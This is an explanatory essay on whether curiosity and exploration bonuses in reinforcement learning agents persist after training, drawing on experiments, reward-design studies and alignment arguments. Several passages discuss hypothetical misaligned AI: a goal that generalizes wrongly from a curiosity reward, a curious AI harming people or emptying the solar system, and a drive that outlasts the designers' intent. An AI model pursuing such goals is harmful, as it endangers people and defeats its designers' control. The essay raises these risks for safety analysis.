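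Further training on level 3 is more informative. The agent got stuck at a point it could not pass and had already learned to predict everything before it, so its bonus fell almost to zero, although nobody had switched it off. Its policy then slowly degenerated, and the average distance dropped from 319 to 98. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. The decline fits a leftover habit that fades with training, and it counts against the idea that the agent sought novelty as an end in itself. However, the agent might have lost its skill at crossing the level while keeping any attraction to new things it had.

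In the same paper, an agent first explored a 3D maze on curiosity alone, then trained in a maze with a different layout and textures, where the only task reward was about 350 steps away. It learned faster and earned more than an agent that trained in the second maze from the start with both curiosity and task rewards. Burda and colleagues cite this kind of evidence to support the view that curiosity is useful preparation for new tasks.

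So exploratory skills can carry over to a task, but the experiment can't show whether they later interfere with it. The paper does not make clear whether the curiosity bonus stayed on during the second stage. Each episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so the agent couldn't wander afterwards, and the results measure its success but not any detours it took.

Better evidence exists on how long learned skills last in general. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes training agents on a whole task when they could already do part of it. One simulated robot arm could already remove a bolt and push an object around a wall, but first had to learn to hammer in a nail and push another object. While learning these early stages, it forgot the later ones, and it did no better overall than an arm trained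 from scratch.

In the dungeon game NetHack, a policy trained to imitate a strong rule-based player scored over 5,000 points, and ordinary further training made it worse. One level is a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward. The agent turned to strategies that earned reward sooner and lost its skill at the puzzle. By the same reasoning, an exploration habit that no longer earns reward should be easy to lose.

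Designers can prevent this loss with methods such as kickstarting, which penalises the new policy for differing from the old one in the situations the agent meets. With this penalty, the NetHack agent scored more than 10,000 points. But the penalty applies to all of the old policy's behaviour, so using it on an agent trained with curiosity might preserve the agent's detours along with its skills. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test this. They also kept an RND bonus on in Montezuma's Revenge, so those runs don't show what happens when the bonus is removed.

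The fading RND bonus that Forbes and colleagues tested in the same game did approach zero during training, and the agent's score collapsed. If the agent had come to value exploration for its own sake, it should have kept exploring. The falling score suggests that it stopped, but only indirectly.

None of these experiments both removes the bonus and introduces a new source of novelty with a known penalty for pursuing it. A direct test could use the television maze from 2018. The experimenter would train one agent with a bonus and another without, perhaps starting the second close to the goal so that it can learn the task. Both would then train on the task reward alone until their routes stopped changing. Finally, the experimenter would place a television off the route in a new maze and count the steps each agent spent there after it had found the goal. The agent trained without a bonus is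 needed for comparison because any agent may look around in an unfamiliar maze. Only a lasting difference between the two would be evidence that the bonus still affected behavior after its removal.

### What the bonus is to the designer and to the agent

On one view, exploration is only ever a means to an end. A bonus stands in for the value of information, which is hard to calculate, and a perfect reasoner would need no bonus. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* defends a version of this view by separating three things that people call curiosity: something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours useful for understanding the world. A capable AI probably needs the behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it makes sense, but according to the essay, this doesn't mean it will value curiosity for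 its own sake.

A comment on the essay goes further, arguing that an agent that had learned the best possible way to explore might look curious to a casual observer but would not value information for its own sake. It would ignore a surprising object whenever the information could not help it, even if a curious person would want to look. In the price test, such an agent should therefore give up nothing for novelty once it knows the novelty is useless.

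The instrumental view describes what a bonus is for, but not what a learning algorithm does with it. Schmidhuber and Barto start from the observation that a reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to raise its total reward, whatever the source. Schmidhuber wrote in 1991 that curiosity could use the same mechanism as ordinary goal-directed learning, with "no need for devising a separate system". Barto agrees, and adds that in an animal every reward signal comes from inside the body. A pat on the head and the solution to a puzzle are both rewarding only because the brain responds to them with a reward signal.

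On this account, a bonus is as much an end for the learner as the task reward is. The designer regards the bonus as an aid to the task, but the learner receives only the sum of the two rewards. This explains exploration well while the bonus is in place, including why a strong bonus outweighs a weak task reward. It also implies that the learner's ends change whenever the designer changes the reward, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to keep seeking novelty after the bonus is removed.

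Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what makes one reward function better than another.

In their experiments, an agent's reward is separate from its success. Success, which the paper calls fitness, is the number of times the agent eats in its lifetime. The agent learns from a reward function, and a search across many reward functions finds the one that leads to the most eating.

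In one small world, the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and drinking did not count towards its fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The penalty gave agents a direct reason to drink, although the purpose of drinking was to let them eat. The best penalty was small, and with larger ones, agents drank so much that they did not eat often enough.

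Another world had two boxes that could contain food. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized opening a box less than just being hungry, so agents opened boxes long before there was food in them. When food arrived, they had already learned how to get it. The search found this reward without guidance, although the researchers had made it possible by letting rewards depend on whether the boxes were open.

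The later paper by Singh and colleagues describes a case where exploration never stops being useful. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two, and the bird cannot see it from a distance. The agent's model assumes that the bird can see everything that matters, so the model keeps predicting worms where the bird found them before. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. When it moved at random, it ate about 61. With the best reward function, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently, it ate about 409.

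Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity can be a basic reward for an animal, as lasting as the reward for food, even if it evolved because it served another purpose. They contrast this with potential-based shaping, whose influence disappears as the agent learns. A permanent bonus that a designer adds for some other purpose could likewise be a basic reward for the agent. But the agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments received the reward throughout their lives, so the results show why a lasting drive can be useful, but not that a drive survives the removal of its reward.

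The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not necessarily aim at reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent acts on those computations. Suppose new scenery always appears on the right in a game. A novelty bonus might teach an agent to look for new scenery, but it might equally teach it to go right. The two agents would behave identically until new scenery appeared on the left.

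On Turner's view, an agent could acquire a lasting goal, but that goal might not be novelty. His view also shows why removing the bonus is not enough to tell the two agents apart, since both might keep going right for a while. Telling them apart requires moving the scenery.

### Which claim fits which agent

When an agent is still training on an exploration bonus, the bonus is a well-supported and usually sufficient explanation for why it explores. As this explanation predicts, the size of the bonus matters. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) tested a curiosity bonus in agents that combine vision and language. A weight between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, while a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from its task and made its exploration noisy. The designers also added a reset to keep the bonus from shrinking too early. These results can be explained without assuming that the agent values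 novelty apart from the bonus.

If a neural network trained by trial and error keeps exploring after the bonus is gone, the most plausible explanation is leftover habit. The Mario agent's decline and the rapid forgetting in NetHack suggest that such a habit fades if training continues. If training stops, the habit can last as long as the network is in use, because the network is no longer being updated. An observer could easily mistake this for a settled preference.

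The best evidence that novelty is sought for its own sake comes from animals. Singh and colleagues cite findings that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one, even though exploring had not led them to food before. The random-region experiment in people is weaker evidence, because participants gave up almost nothing by persisting and some may have hoped for a better prize.

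For language models, thin evidence suggests that an exploration drive does not outlast its purpose. GPT-6 Astra wasted fewer actions on ARC-AGI-3 than a model with a strong preference for novelty should have. But that result covers one model in one kind of game, and it does not show how a large novelty bonus during training would affect a model's later behavior.

### Curiosity as a deliberate goal

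Some designers want an exploration drive to last. Barto suggests that machines could use their idle time to practise skills they may need later, much as children do when they play. He expects this to make them more competent and therefore safer in settings nobody foresaw. He thinks curiosity is mainly for learning to control the environment, and that prediction is useful because it helps with control.

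Schmidhuber puts prediction first. In his later work, the agent stores its experience in compressed form and receives a reward whenever it finds a shorter description:

reward = length of the old description − length of the new description

A record of 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1 takes 1,000 bits to store digit by digit. If the agent notices the pattern and can describe the record in 20 bits, it earns a one-time reward of 980, the number of bits saved. A record of 1,000 coin tosses has no such pattern, so the agent almost certainly needs about 1,000 bits to describe the tosses, however long it studies them, and earns nothing. The reward for any one subject runs out, but the drive is permanent, and the agent moves on to whatever it can compress next.

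Laurent Orseau and colleagues designed agents whose only goal is knowledge. A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of worlds it might be in, gives each a probability, and acts to find out which one is real. Orseau designed the first versions, from 2011, for worlds without randomness, where surprise and information are the same. If 16 worlds are equally likely and an observation rules out 12 of them, that observation had a probability of 1/4. It therefore carries two bits of surprise, and the agent's uncertainty also falls by two bits, from four to two.

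A knowledge-seeking agent rewarded for surprise would keep tossing a coin it already knew to be fair, because each result is unpredictable even though it teaches the agent nothing. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined an agent that maximises information gain instead, and proved that it does not count noise as information. With 16 possible worlds, this agent can gain at most four bits. After that it has no reason to prefer one action to another, so its drive to explore can end even if it has no other goal. In a world complex enough to keep it uncertain, it may never reach that point.

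These agents are mathematical ideals, but in July 2023 Elon Musk proposed something similar as a safety plan for his new company, xAI. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. He also preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

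In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that being interesting does not ensure good treatment, since scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn more efficiently from a few thousand dissections and many simulations than from a living society. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually know enough about them and move on. A reward that runs out keeps an agent from fixating on a noisy television, but here it would also remove the AI's reason to protect people.

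Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. If trainers reward an AI for actions that look curious, several goals would fit that training. One is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting it is to people, and an AI might best achieve that goal by emptying the solar system. Another is to study whatever is most complex by some formal measure, which could turn out to be random noise, as happens on a small scale with the noisy television. Like Turner, Alexander argues that the reward does not determine which goal the agent learns.

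A defender could answer that curiosity need not be the only goal. Alexander agrees, and calls understanding the universe an admirable aim that cannot be the whole safety strategy. He prefers an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop.

xAI released a chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. Grok is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions, so it did not put the proposal to the test. Whether a machine with curiosity as its dominant goal would spare people remains a matter of argument.

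### A drive that may be both needed and hazardous

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible brain-like AI, argues that a built-in curiosity drive may be needed early in training and dangerous later. A learner that starts with no knowledge of the world cannot work out that information will be useful, so something has to reward it for seeking information. Once it understands enough, it can seek information as a means to its goals, as people do when they read a dull book because it will help them with something they care about. Byrnes thinks designers could probably turn the drive off at that stage without making the AI less capable.

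An AI that values its own curiosity may sometimes satisfy it in ways that harm people. For example, it might want both to rescue someone from a burning house and to see how people behave in a fire. Better planning would not resolve this conflict, because the AI would plan for both goals.

People disagree about whether the drive is needed. A commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points out that machines can pool their experience and learn from records of human behaviour, including human mistakes. Copies of an agent could also each commit to acting on a different guess about the world, so that the group explores even though no copy is curious. Another commenter replies that planning may be enough for a superintelligence to explore usefully, but that an agent has to become superintelligent first.

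The experiments support Byrnes's view of agents that start with no knowledge, since the agent without a bonus never found the goal in the nine-room maze. They support the critics' view of language models, which start with a great deal of human knowledge and can explore a new game without a bonus during play.

Turning the drive off removes the hazard only if the agent has not come to value novelty as an end. More training should wear away a leftover habit, but an AI that had come to value novelty might keep acting on that value. If the network were frozen, its designers could not watch the behaviour fade. The removal tests described above would therefore be useful to anyone planning to use curiosity only at the start.

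### Curiosity that stops

Another approach is to build a drive that ends by itself. In *Specific Machine Curiosity*, Ady (2023) draws on studies of people and animals to propose five properties for machine curiosity. One is cessation when satisfied: a reader who is curious about how a detective story ends stops being curious after reading the ending. Another is that curiosity is directed at a particular unknown, such as the murderer, whom the reader can describe but not yet identify. An ordinary novelty bonus isn't tied to a particular question, so finding an answer can't end it.

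Barto similarly distinguishes looking for a particular website from looking for the best wine. The first search ends when you find the site, but the second could continue until you had tried every wine. Reinforcement learning is like the second search, because the agent maximises total reward and no amount is enough. Barto regards this as a strength, since it keeps a system learning, but it also means that a designer who wants curiosity to stop has to build the stopping point into the reward.

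Resolving one question does not end the drive to explore. Ady's list also includes voluntary exposure, which means going out of one's way to find things to be curious about, as people do when they browse in a bookshop. Barto describes similar behavior in rats that could run around two loops with striped walls, one of which gave them a more varied view. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop often switched to the more complex one, but the reverse was rare. One explanation is that familiar patterns come to seem simpler, so the animals keep looking for something slightly more complex.

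A machine with both properties would leave a television after finding the answer it was searching for, and might then look for another. Whether this helped with its task would depend on how often it searched and what it gave up to do so. Ady built a simple reinforcement learner that combined aiming at a particular unknown, stopping when satisfied and voluntary exposure, and tested it in small simulated worlds. Ady's thesis presents the agent as a proof of concept, so it leaves open how a large network would detect that it had found its answer.
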